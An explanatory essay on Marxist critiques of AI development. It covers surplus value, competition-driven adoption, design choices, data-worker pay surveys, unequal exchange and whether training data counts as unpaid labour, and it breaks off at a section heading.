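# Marxist critiques of AI development: profit, accumulation and the public interest

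## What is a Marxist critique of AI?

A Marxist critique of artificial intelligence uses a theory of capitalism to explain how companies build and use AI. The theory comes from Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist whose main work, *Capital*, began to appear in 1867. Marx wrote about cotton mills, potteries and steam engines, and present-day Marxists apply his theory to data centres, chatbots and the people who label training data. They do so because, in their view, AI companies face the same pressures as the mill owners did. They have to sell at a profit and keep reinvesting that profit or lose out to rivals.

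Marxism is the largest tradition in critical political economy, the study of how ownership, class and power shape an economy. Much of the analysis in this field can be done without Marx's theory of profit. Verdegem (2023), in *Critical AI Studies Meets Critical Political Economy*, separates the AI industry's economic power, seen in its drift towards monopoly, from its symbolic power, the influence of dominant ideas about what sort of AI society people need. Marxists are a minority among academic critics of AI. Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, collected 300 critical articles on AI and found the vocabulary of class mostly in one subfield, while race and gender came up throughout.

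### Three claims

Marxist writing on AI ranges widely, but three claims carry most of the weight, and it is possible to test each one separately.

The first claim is that firms competing for profit decide what AI to build, for whom and how fast based on what they expect to earn. In Justie's interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Nick Dyer-Witheford, a Canadian media scholar who has written on Marx and computing since the 1990s, says that a few giant corporations direct almost all AI development, with help from governments that want AI for national security. It would count against the first claim if large firms regularly paid for useful systems with no prospect of a return, or dropped lucrative ones that were legal.

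Marxists also claim that the gains from AI accumulate with the owners of capital. This claim can be tested against figures on wages, profits, prices and shareholdings. It would be false if most of the gain went to workers as higher pay and shorter hours, or to users as cheaper services.

The remaining claim is that firms put profit and accumulation ahead of social concerns, protecting safety, privacy, jobs and the environment only as far as profit allows or the law compels. This can be tested only where profit and social concerns conflict. A bank will pay more for a chatbot that keeps customer data private, so a profit-seeking developer and a public-spirited one would both fix a leak. They would act differently if the fix cost more than it brought in.

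Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. Profit might direct AI development while users get most of the gains because competition keeps prices low. Firms might neglect safety because governments are racing for military advantage, rather than for the reason Marxists give. All three claims could be true even if Marx was wrong about where profit comes from.

### The basic concepts

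Marx's account of profit begins with two ways of using money. In *Capital Volume One*, he describes a farmer who sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Once the farmer has the clothes, the process is over. Marx writes this as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110 instead goes from money to a commodity and back to money. Since the merchant starts and ends with money, the exchange makes sense only if the second sum is larger. Marx therefore writes it as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, the original sum plus an increment. Capital is money that someone puts through this circuit to get more money back. A company that spends $1 billion on chips, electricity and engineers and then sells access to the resulting model for $1.2 billion has completed one round. The circuit has no natural end, because the £110 can start another round just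 as the £100 started the first.

Marx calls the increment, ΔM, surplus value. He assumes that everyone pays full value for what they buy, so cheating cannot be the general source of profit. He traces surplus value to one peculiar commodity, labour power, which is the mental and physical capacities a person uses in producing anything useful. Workers sell it because they are legally free to do so and have nothing else to sell for a living. Its value is the labour time needed to produce what a worker and their family need, including food, housing and training. Marx adds that this amount depends on a country's history and customs as well as on bodily need.

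A worker sells the capacity to work, and the employer has to turn that capacity into actual work. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) locate exploitation in the difference between the capacity and the work. An AI laboratory that hires a programmer for a year buys her ability to write code, but how much she writes depends partly on how her managers organise her work.

Marx divides a firm's spending into constant capital (c), which buys machines, buildings and materials, and variable capital (v), which pays wages. For an AI developer, chips and electricity are constant capital, and the pay of researchers and data labellers is variable capital. The names reflect Marx's claim that only the capital spent on labour power can grow in production. In his account, a machine passes its own value on to the product bit by bit as it wears out, so a machine that cost £150 adds at most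 £150 over its lifetime, however useful it is. Because of this claim, Marxists argue over whether a firm with hardly any workers could still be a source of profit.

### One working day

Suppose a worker earns $200 a day for eight hours of checking and correcting chatbot answers, and each hour of her work adds $50 of new value to what the company sells, or $400 a day. After four hours she has produced the equivalent of her wage, but the company has bought the whole day, so she works four more. The $200 of value from those hours goes to the company, and Marxists call it surplus value. They call the hours that cover the wage necessary labour and the rest surplus labour. The rate of surplus value is the ratio of surplus value to wages, here 200/200 or 100 per cent.

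If the company also uses up $100 of electricity and equipment in the course of the day, the day's product is worth

c + v + s = $100 + $200 + $200 = $500.

The $100 merely reappears in the product, and her labour adds the other $400. The ratio is the same in Marx's own example, where six hours of a twelve-hour day cover the wage. Marx measures value in labour time. The dollars here are for illustration, and the $50 would not appear in the company's books. The worker could not identify the moment when she starts working for the company's benefit either. As Qin and Cheon note, employers pay wages only when the work is over, so the wage looks like payment for all eight hours.

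An employer can raise surplus value in two ways, the first of which is to get more labour out of the worker. With a nine-hour day and the same wage, surplus labour rises from four hours to five, surplus value rises to $250 and the rate rises to 125 per cent. A faster pace has a similar effect because it packs more labour into each hour, and employers can use software that monitors workers and sets their targets to speed up work. Marx calls surplus value gained this way absolute surplus value.

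The other way is for machinery to make food, clothing and other necessities cheaper to produce across the economy. Three hours' labour may then be enough to cover the same standard of living. The wage can fall to $150 without the worker losing any goods, and an eight-hour day again yields $250 of surplus value, now at a rate of about 167 per cent. Marx calls this relative surplus value, and widespread automation by AI could produce it if it made the things workers buy cheaper.

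In Marxist theory, exploitation is a technical term meaning that workers produce more value than they receive. A machine-learning engineer with high pay and good working conditions can therefore be exploited.

### Accumulation and fetishism

The owner of a firm can spend surplus value on personal consumption or reinvest it as further capital, which is called accumulation. Marx holds that competition leaves owners little choice, because they must keep expanding their capital to preserve it. A cloud company that spends last year's profits on new data centres is accumulating.

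Commodity fetishism, which people often confuse with a love of shopping, is Marx's term for mistaking a relation between people for a property of a thing. Producers in a market economy work separately and meet only through what they exchange, so their relations take the form of prices. Marx writes that it eventually seems as natural for a ton of iron and two ounces of gold to be equal in value as for a pound of each to weigh the same. This appearance persists even after people understand it, which Marx compares to the way the atmosphere stayed the same after chemists discovered the gases in it.

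The sentence "AI is taking our jobs" is a modern example, since it credits software with a decision that employers make. John Bellamy Foster, the American sociologist who edits the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, applies the idea more broadly in his 2026 essay *The Fetishism of AI*, reprinted in Janata Weekly. He argues that people see AI as pure computational logic and markets as natural, so AI's expansion for profit looks unstoppable. Foster sees this subordination to profit as a social arrangement, not a fact about neural networks.

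### Greedy executives and liberal critics

This critique is about the pressures on AI companies rather than the character of the people who run them. Marx writes of the capitalist's "boundless greed after riches", but he calls this greed "the effect of the social mechanism", unlike the miser's, which he treats as a personal quirk. In his chapter on the working day, he describes employers who worked people to an early death. He insists that this did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", since competition imposes the same conduct on them all.

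If greed were the problem, a kinder chief executive would run the company differently. On Marx's account, the kinder executive soon behaves much like the old one or loses the market to a rival who does. Marx describes owners as torn between accumulating money and enjoying it, but in his theory private generosity cannot determine how an industry develops.

Marxist critiques are closer to liberal ones, and the difference is easier to miss. Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google treat people's private experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping their behaviour. She regards this as a rogue form of capitalism that democratic law should rein in. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology spreads prosperity only when the direction of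 innovation favours it and workers and citizens have enough power to claim a share. Their remedies include breaking up the largest technology firms, taxing digital advertising and subsidising technology that makes workers more useful.

Marxists agree with much of this description but disagree about what has gone wrong. Zuboff, like Acemoglu and Johnson, thinks an economy run by private owners could work well but has been corrupted or misdirected. Marxists think the problem is private ownership of production itself, along with the competition it brings. Justie put to Dyer-Witheford the objection that surveillance and capitalism have long gone together and that Zuboff had overstated how new their combination is. He answered that capitalism has a persistent logic, "the commodification of everything", and that the way it does this periodically changes.

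Marxists can think regulation is useful, as Marx did. In his history of the English factory laws, he describes how the Ten Hours' Act, which limited the working day of women and young people, came into force in May 1848. Mill owners responded by moving workers in and out of the mills in shifts across a fifteen-hour day, so that inspectors could not tell how long each had worked. Local magistrates, some of them mill owners, acquitted the offenders, and in February 1850 a high court ruled in the owners' favour. Workers protested in Lancashire and Yorkshire, and by August Parliament had passed a new act that ended the shift system. Marx credits these laws with a recovery in factory workers' health, and he reports that the owners eventually resigned themselves to them. He concluded that employers disregard workers' health unless society forces them to do otherwise. A liberal reformer could cite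 the same episode as evidence that law can restrain an industry without removing its owners.

### The main strands

Marxists share this vocabulary but use it for different purposes. Value theorists ask what happens to value and profit when machines replace living labour. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the apparent conflict between AI and Marx's labour theory of value. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) contains a formal model in which an AI system that replaces workers may cut costs and raise output but creates no new value.

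Labour process theorists study control in the workplace. Harry Braverman, who revived the subject in the 1970s, argued that managers break skilled work into simple steps and keep the planning for themselves. The sociologist Michael Burawoy replied that employers also win workers' consent, for instance when meeting a quota becomes a game that workers enjoy.

Theorists of monopoly capital follow the American economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, who argued in 1966 that giant firms earn more surplus than they can find profitable uses for. *Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Economics* applies their framework to AI investment. The economist Cecilia Rikap has developed a newer version of the theory about intellectual monopolies, firms whose power rests on turning knowledge many others produced into their own assets.

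Crisis theorists see the AI boom as a symptom of problems elsewhere in the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke (2026) argues that the surge in investment is more a response to declining profitability and excess capital than the basis of a new productive era.

Post-operaismo, which grew out of the Italian workers' movement of the 1960s and 1970s, emphasises shared knowledge. As *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) recounts, Antonio Negri used Marx's phrase "general intellect" to mean a living capacity of collective labour, whose value capital captures. Yann Moulier-Boutang called the resulting economy cognitive capitalism. Some in this current expect AI to strengthen the people whose knowledge it draws on. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) reject both that hope and left accelerationism, the view that socialists should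 welcome rapid automation because it could free people from wage labour. They expect AI to make capital less dependent on human beings and workers to gradually lose what bargaining power they have.

Ecological Marxists study the energy and raw materials that accumulation consumes, and they deny that computing power can free capitalism from natural limits. Foster is also a leading ecological Marxist, but his argument that "monopoly-finance capital" controls AI comes from the tradition of Baran and Sweezy.

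## Why would profit decide which AI gets built?

The strands of Marxism disagree about what AI will do to workers and profits, but they can all draw on an argument in *Capital* about why machines spread. A firm that adopts a labour-saving machine before its rivals earns extra profit. Once the rivals copy it, the extra profit disappears, and firms without the machine lose money until they adopt it or close. Marx was writing about textile mills, but the argument isn't specific to them.

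The Marxist answer depends on the difference between the time one firm takes to make something and the time the trade normally takes. In Marx's theory, the normal time sets the value of a commodity. He calls it socially necessary labour time, the time producers need when they work with the usual tools, skill and effort. A coat is therefore worth the same whether a slow or a fast tailor made it.

### One firm adopts AI

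Suppose a legal brief normally takes ten hours and, as in the chatbot worker's day, each hour of work adds $50 of value and costs the firm $25 in wages. The brief sells for $500, the lawyer gets $250 and the firm keeps the other $250. These figures exclude rent, materials and, more importantly, the price of the AI system.

One firm then buys a system that finds the relevant cases and writes a first draft, and its lawyers finish a brief in five hours. Other firms still need ten hours, so a brief is still worth $500. But the firm's lawyers now produce twice as many briefs, and to find clients for all of them it charges $400, the value of eight hours. Each brief contains only five hours of labour, so the firm gains three hours' worth, or $150, on top of its ordinary surplus value.

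The early adopter's rivals start to lose clients. If they match the $400 price while still taking ten hours, they keep $150 a brief instead of $250, so they buy the system too. Once everyone has it, five hours is the normal time, the price falls to $250 and the early adopter loses its extra gain. A firm that still takes ten hours receives the value of only five, and its wage bill alone equals the price.

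| | Price of a brief | Wages | Left for the firm | Left per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm before AI | $500 | $250 | $250 | $25 |
| Early adopter | $400 | $125 | $275 | $55 |
| Rival that matches the price without AI | $400 | $250 | $150 | $15 |
| Any adopter once all have AI | $250 | $125 | $125 | $25 |
| Firm that still takes ten hours | $250 | $250 | $0 | $0 |

Marx gives a similar example that includes the cost of materials. Workers make twelve articles in a twelve-hour day, worth a shilling each. One owner doubles the output, which lowers the value of his own articles to ninepence each, and sells them at tenpence. His surplus value rises from one shilling a day to three. The rule that labour time determines value, "acting as a coercive law of competition", then forces his competitors to adopt the new method.

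The firms in the table end up with the same $25 an hour as before, while their clients pay half as much, so owners don't always gain from new machinery. Marx argues that owners as a group gain only through relative surplus value, so the product that gets cheaper must be something workers live on or something used to make those goods. Individual owners don't have to aim at this. Each one wants the temporary extra profit, which is available whether the product is bread or legal briefs.

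An economist who rejects Marx's theory of value can accept most of this argument by replacing labour time with cost. But it depends on real competition, because a law firm with loyal clients or a protected speciality could keep spending ten hours on the same work for years.

### From the users of AI to its developers

Competition among buyers affects what AI developers can sell. Once some law firms have a product that halves drafting time, their rivals must buy it or risk losing business. A tenants' group might have just as much use for a system that contests evictions, but it has little money and no competitors that could put it out of business for going without. Developers looking for revenue will therefore tend to build for the law firms.

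Competition between developers also affects how fast they work. Marx noticed that a machine can lose value without wearing out, because someone builds a cheaper or better one. He compared a machine that runs sixteen hours a day for seven and a half years with one that runs eight hours a day for fifteen. Both do the same amount of work, but the first owner recovers the money in half the time and runs less risk of owning an outdated machine. An AI developer with expensive chips and a model that competitors may soon overtake has the same reason to release products early and keep the chips running day and night.

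Marx's evidence that competition ruins firms comes from the British cotton industry. Between 1861 and 1868 the number of cotton factories fell by 338, to 2,549, and the workforce fell by about 50,500, while the number of spindles rose by 1.6 million. Marx concluded that fewer capitalists now owned more productive machinery. But the American Civil War cut off much of the industry's raw cotton in those years, so competition over machinery cannot explain all the closures. Marx's table also shows that between 1857 and 1861 the industry grew from 2,210 factories to 2,887 and added more than 70,000 workers. A trade can mechanise without losing firms when demand grows quickly enough.

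### Marx and Friedman

In the legal example, the price of a brief falls to $250 whatever the partners of the law firms want. One might buy the AI system to get rich, another to avoid laying people off, and a third reluctantly, because she thinks junior lawyers learn by drafting.

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) takes this separation of motive and outcome further by modelling capital as a single system whose goals can differ from those of the people inside it. Its definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to maximise a reward. Carissimo and Korecki point out that most people want to protect the environment, yet capital keeps growing by damaging it. The model cannot explain why this happens, because it assumes that every agent of capital seeks more capital. Marx's explanation is that firms that seek less lose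 their customers.

The American economist Milton Friedman, a leading defender of free markets, reached a similar conclusion in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He thought businessmen who talked of their social conscience were unknowingly preaching socialism. He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and has a duty to do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers without having been elected to do so.

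Friedman also doubted that such an executive would last. Shareholders might fire him, and customers and employees could leave for producers with fewer scruples. This is close to Marx's coercive law, except that Friedman approved of it. He saw it as a virtue of competition that people can do good "only at their own expense". On his view, if the head of an AI company delays a product for safety tests that neither the law nor the company's interest requires, that executive is spending other people's money.

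Friedman and Marx disagree about whether owners are free to give up profit. For Friedman, a manager's duty depends on what the owners want, so if a group of people set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, the manager's job is to provide that service. He also has no objection to an individual proprietor who gives up profit for a cause. Marx describes a pressure to make a profit that acts on owners as much as on managers. Even a charity that develops AI has to pay as much as everyone else for chips and engineers, and its models will look poor if it cannot keep up.

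Friedman's essay also suggests that the pressure has limits, since he would have had little reason to criticize executives for good works if competition left no room for them. He adds that large corporations are more likely than individual proprietors to have monopoly power, which would let them pass the cost of their causes on to others. It follows that competition constrains firms more in a crowded trade such as legal drafting than in an industry run by a few very rich firms, which is how Marxists themselves describe AI development.

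### Does profit shape the machine itself?

In the legal example the AI system already exists, and competition only spreads it. A stronger claim is that owners' interests also shape the design of machines. Marx thought this happened at least some of the time, and wrote that one could compile a whole history of inventions made since 1830 purely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. He cites James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who improved his machinery in response to the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth told a commission that self-acting tools had let him cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and had considerably increased his profits.

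The political theorist Langdon Winner gives a clearer case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made harvesting machines, spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry. The new machines needed only unskilled labour, but they produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick was fighting the moulders' union at the time and wanted to get rid of the skilled men who had organised the union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

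Winner, who is not a Marxist, criticises both people who think technology develops by its own logic and social scientists, including Marxists, who look only for the powerful interests behind a machine and ignore the machine. His best-known example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which he says the planner Robert Moses built to keep out buses and the poor and Black people who rode them. That story is shaky, and Limited Inc's *you say tomato and i say oppression* (2006) lists the objections, including that the buses of the 1920s were not twelve feet high and that other New York highway structures were just as low. Critics have disputed the McCormick case much less.

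The McCormick case supports the claim that owners choose machines for control as well as for output. It fits less well with the legal example, where the cheaper method always wins, because McCormick paid more for worse castings and stayed in business. A Marxist can reply that a docile workforce is worth money later. That may be true, but then choosing either the cheaper machine or the more expensive one would count as evidence for the theory.

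In Winner's account, the mechanical tomato harvester favoured the biggest businesses even though it came from a public university. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. It cut harvesting costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

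Often, though, more than one design can be profitable. Winner cites the historian David Noble's work on two kinds of automated machine tool that used similar components. Record/playback tools copied the movements of a skilled machinist, while numerical control ran on instructions that programmers wrote elsewhere. Numerical control gave managers more power over the shop floor. A law firm could face a similar choice today. One AI system might write the brief and leave a junior lawyer to check it, while another might let the lawyer write it and then look for errors and missing cases. If both bring the time down to five hours, the figures in the table cannot explain why a firm picks one of them, but the partners' wish to depend less on their lawyers might.

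### Pasquinelli's history of AI

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, argues that the way employers divide and measure work is built into AI. He starts with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. According to Spring Magazine's review of the book, Babbage held that machinery "imitates and replaces a previous division of labour". Managers first break a job into simple steps, and someone then builds a machine that performs them.

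Babbage also argued that dividing a job lets an employer work out how much of each grade of labour it needs and buy only that much. A law firm that separates citation checking from argument, for example, can pay a paralegal to do the checking. Pasquinelli takes this to mean that dividing work is also a way to measure workers and rank their skills.

Pasquinelli then traces measurement into the twentieth century. Psychologists developed psychometrics, the statistical testing of mental abilities. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt drew on both its methods and theories of the brain to design the perceptron, an early artificial neural network and an ancestor of today's models. In the book's conclusion, which e-flux published, Pasquinelli argues that AI grew out of automating these measurements rather than out of attempts to explain intelligence. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation".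 An engineer building a loom had to study the weaver's task, but a single large model trained on text and images can draft, translate and caption without anyone designing a separate machine for each task.

Pasquinelli's account is strongest on Babbage, who wrote about factories and calculating engines together, and weaker on later links between labour and technology. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, objects that the perceptron material does not concretely explain how relations between workers and employers drive technological development. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* is more sympathetic but also finds the connection between the perceptron and the division of labour underdeveloped.

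Pasquinelli (2024), in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, replied that Kohlbry had turned the book's politics upside down. He also criticises other theorists for arguing by analogy, for example from the form of money to the form of thought, and says scholars often start with an analogy but do not usually build a thesis on one. Yet his own conclusion draws an analogy too, describing machine-learning models as "homologous" to industrial machines because both imitate an existing arrangement of tasks and relations. To show that employers' needs shaped neural networks, he would need cases in which researchers or their funders chose one design over another because of those needs. Noble's work on machine tools is a comparison of that kind, but it is hard to find an equivalent for the perceptron.

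Other Marxists accept Pasquinelli's history of AI but object to his politics. In *BOOK REVIEW—The Eye of the Master*, written for an Australian Marxist-Leninist party, Alex M and Duncan B (2026) highly recommend the book but think his remedy, patiently dismantling AI monopolies dataset by dataset, misses the need for a more revolutionary approach.

### Who are "we"?

In *Marx on AI*, the British economics writer Chris Dillow (2026) argues that capitalists will largely decide how to use the technology, and will do so in their own interests. He picks out three recent books in which "we" robotise our work or replace judgement with rules, and says there is no such "we". "Nobody works for an algorithm", he writes; people work for whoever owns it. He concedes that all three authors see this, and that one of them, Sarah O'Connor, asks outright who the "we" is, but he thinks they may not stress it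 enough.

Dillow is right that a warehouse worker has little say over the software that sets her pace. But his "us and them" doesn't quite fit the legal example, where the partners didn't have much choice either. A Marxist could say that competition forces firms to adopt AI and that owners decide the rest, such as whether the system assists the lawyer or supervises her. If so, owners have the most power when several designs are about equally profitable.

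### What profit leaves open

Profit does not explain the origins of neural networks well. According to New Left Review, the research looked "positively deluded" for most of its history and was long confined to academic and research settings. Researchers persisted out of curiosity and conviction, some with military funding, but hardly anyone was making money from it. The Marxist argument is better at explaining why companies invested heavily in neural networks once the technology worked, and which uses they pursued.

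Consumers also influence which AI gets built. A company needs buyers to turn money into more money, and competition doesn't force anyone to ask a chatbot for a recipe. If people dislike a product, the developer has to change it. But consumers' influence depends on having money or being valuable to advertisers, so a wealthy user's tastes count for more than a poor user's needs.

Open-weight models seem harder to explain by profit, because their developers let anyone download and run a model that was expensive to make. One Marxist answer is that a free model can weaken a rival that sells access to its own, or bring in customers for computing power. Friedman similarly argued that a company may be generous to its town in order to attract good workers. But any gift can be explained as an investment in hindsight, so a test of this answer would have to name the expected return in advance. Universities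 and charities also release models, and they have no shareholders to reward. Open models also speed up the copying in Marx's argument, since a law firm's rivals can adopt them without waiting for a vendor. A legal-aid charity can adapt an open model to needs that no commercial developer would have served, although it still has no say in how the original developer trained the model.

Wages and law also affect which machines are profitable. In the legal example, the AI system saves five hours of a lawyer's time, or $125 in wages, so the firm will pay $100 a brief for it but not $150. If $150 represents three hours of other people's labour, then even at that price the system would reduce the total work in a brief from ten hours to eight. The firm still rejects it because it compares the price with the wages saved, not the labour saved. If lawyers' wages rose to $35 an hour, the system would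 save $175 and the firm would buy it at $150.

Marx collected real examples. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine that the English did not use, because English stone-breakers were so badly paid that the machine would have cost more. Mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament banned women and children under ten from working in the mines. In parts of the woollen industry, owners brought in machines after the Factory Acts limited children's hours, because they now needed two sets of children instead of one and parents would not accept lower pay for children working half the time.

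## Whose work does AI depend on, and whose does it replace?

Data workers help train AI systems by labelling images, rating chatbot answers and reviewing violent posts, often for outsourcing firms that sell the service to AI developers. In *AI Under Capital*, Ulbricht argues that companies keep paying them a few cents a task because automating the tasks would take more capital. Similarly, English stone-breakers in the nineteenth century kept their jobs because they cost less than a machine.

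### Data workers

The best-known report on their pay, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), is almost four years old. It found that outsourced workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for work that made ChatGPT less toxic. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in East Africa.

More recent figures come from three small surveys. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025, recruited through a workers' messaging channel. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) collected 81 replies with the help of a content moderators' union, 67 of them from people who were out of work. For WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), researchers and Kenya's Data Labelers Association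 surveyed 57 people just after more than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs because Meta ended its contract with Sama.

| | Pay | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Most common band $200–300 a month | 65 of 134 worked 40–60 hours a week |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 34 of 58 earned $251–500 a month, 13 earned less | 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours a day |
| WageIndicator | Average of about $170 a month for women and $200 for men from their main employer | Women averaged 20 unpaid hours a month |

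Someone who earns $250 a month for a fifty-hour week makes about $1.15 an hour, so pay doesn't seem to have improved much since Perrigo's report. All three surveys found people through workers' organisations, which probably brought in more aggrieved workers than a random sample would have, but random sampling isn't possible because there is no register of data workers. WageIndicator's results are less bleak on the legal minimum wage. It found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living and work costs.

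Wilson and colleagues also found that the sixty respondents who saw graphic content every day earned no more than the others, even after accounting for hours and experience. Economists usually expect unpleasant work to pay more, because workers can otherwise go elsewhere. The lack of a premium suggests that these workers have few other options.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers helped five workers use European data protection law to demand their own employment records. One content moderator had a contract as a customer service representative, at 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month. Sama renewed one contract for a single week. Its secrecy agreements lasted five years after the job ended and covered information about employees, which made it risky for workers to compare conditions. Five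 workers are too few to represent the industry, but the evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

Outside pressure has had some effect. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on their treatment of workers, initially gave Sama no points. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, the company then made 24 policy changes and scored five out of ten in 2023, but fell to three in the follow-up.

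Low pay isn't confined to poor countries. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for that time.

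### Chips and data centres

Some workers further up the supply chain are in a much stronger position. Micron, an American company that makes memory chips in Taiwan, earned nearly $85 billion in its latest financial year, ten times as much as the year before. According to Business Standard's *Micron workers reject 68 months' pay, seek share of AI boom profits* (2026), Micron's Taiwanese workers turned down a record payout because they wanted a permanent formula linking their pay to operating profit. Then in October, about a dozen workers staged the first strike in Taiwan's chip industry, according to Wilkins's *You Know These AI Chips That Are Making Billions of Dollars?* (2026). A union of about 2,300 workers later rejected a deal that another union had signed.

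The Micron dispute fits Marx's technical meaning of exploitation better than the everyday one, because the workers are arguing over who gets the surplus and are not destitute. They have leverage because Micron cannot easily move a chip factory, whereas Meta could leave Nairobi by ending a contract.

The boom has also lengthened the working day, producing what Marx called absolute surplus value. Overtime in two of Taiwan's AI-related manufacturing sectors reached a record for April, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI boom pushes overtime to new high in Taiwan's key tech sectors* (2026). Migrants seem to fare worst. BHRRC's *Taiwan* summarises an investigation in which Filipino workers at factories supplying Nvidia and others alleged sixteen-hour days. For *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (2026), McNamara and Daalder spoke to an electrical tester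 on a week-by-week contract at a Google site in Belgium. After almost ten hours at work, he agreed to run two last tests without fetching his protective suit, because he had seen people lose their jobs for refusing.

### Unequal exchange

Low wages in Kenya don't by themselves show that richer countries gain at Kenya's expense. The economist Arghiri Emmanuel used his theory of unequal exchange to argue that rich countries do gain this way from trade with poor ones. In his account, profit rates tend to even out between countries because investors can move their money, but wages don't because most workers can't move. Goods from low-wage countries therefore sell cheaply, and those countries have to export the product of many hours of work to buy goods that took only a few hours to make in high-wage countries.

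If an American data worker earns $15 an hour and a Kenyan one earns $1.15, an hour's pay in the United States buys about thirteen hours of labelling in Nairobi. According to the theory, this transfers value to the client even if every employer is honest and makes only a normal profit, because the client gains from the low price. An outsourcing firm that paid its workers more couldn't end the transfer, since clients could switch to a cheaper firm.

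Timcke calls data annotation an extreme case of unequal exchange, and cites an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that the global South loses $2.2 trillion a year through trade of all kinds. Marxists disagree about who gains. Zak Cope argues that workers in rich countries benefit too, while John Smith emphasises the corporations. The American survey poses a problem for Cope's argument, at least for data workers, who compete with the people whose low wages he says benefit them.

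A mainstream economist would say that Kenyan wages reflect low productivity across the Kenyan economy, and that foreign demand for labelling raises wages if it has any effect on them. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67 per cent among young Kenyans, so many data workers might otherwise have no job. Annotation supports Emmanuel's argument better than most exports do, because workers in both countries can use the same software on the same tasks. Even so, the thirteen hours are a transfer of value only if labour time is the right measure of what the two sides exchange. Someone who rejects that measure can still object to the wages, but would regard the work as a cheap service and not, as Emmanuel does, as a loss of value.

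Timcke also notes that labour costs are small compared with computing costs. If so, developers could pay annotators much more without raising the price of a model by much. Competition between developers is then a weak excuse for the low pay, although competition between outsourcing firms remains a good explanation.

### Is training data unpaid labour?

Writers, artists and internet users have also contributed to AI, mostly without a contract or a fee. Marxists disagree about whether this makes them workers for the AI companies. Christian Fuchs, a theorist of digital media, argues that people who use advertising-funded platforms produce data that the platforms sell, and so produce surplus value without a wage. Liu (2025) argues in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that if Fuchs is right, AI could shrink waged employment while the unpaid digital workforce grows.

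Marx himself defined productive labour more narrowly, as labour that capital buys in order to make a profit. His example was John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm makes silk and later sold it for £5. Marx counted a hack writing to order for a publisher as a productive worker, but not Milton. A novelist whose book ended up in a training set is closer to Milton in her relation to the AI company, because the company never hired her or set her deadlines.

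Marxists who take this view usually compare the scraping of the internet to the enclosure of common land. Marx complained that Parliament had handed 3.5 million acres of commons to landlords between 1801 and 1831 without compensating the rural population. Wilson and colleagues similarly describe big platforms' use of people's data as appropriation. One weakness of the comparison is that scraping doesn't take a novel away from its author the way enclosure took grazing land from villagers. The novelist's loss comes later, if readers or publishers turn to a model's output instead of hers.

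The two accounts imply different remedies. If the problem is unpaid labour, the remedy is wages, whereas appropriation could be remedied through consent, licence fees or common ownership. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a title, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The amount did not depend on how long a book took to write, so the payment worked as compensation for appropriation rather than as a wage.

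The labour account fits much better when the data come from people at work. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested replies to everyone. The employer had already paid for the labour that produced those conversations, and now used it a second time.

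### Deskilling and algorithmic management

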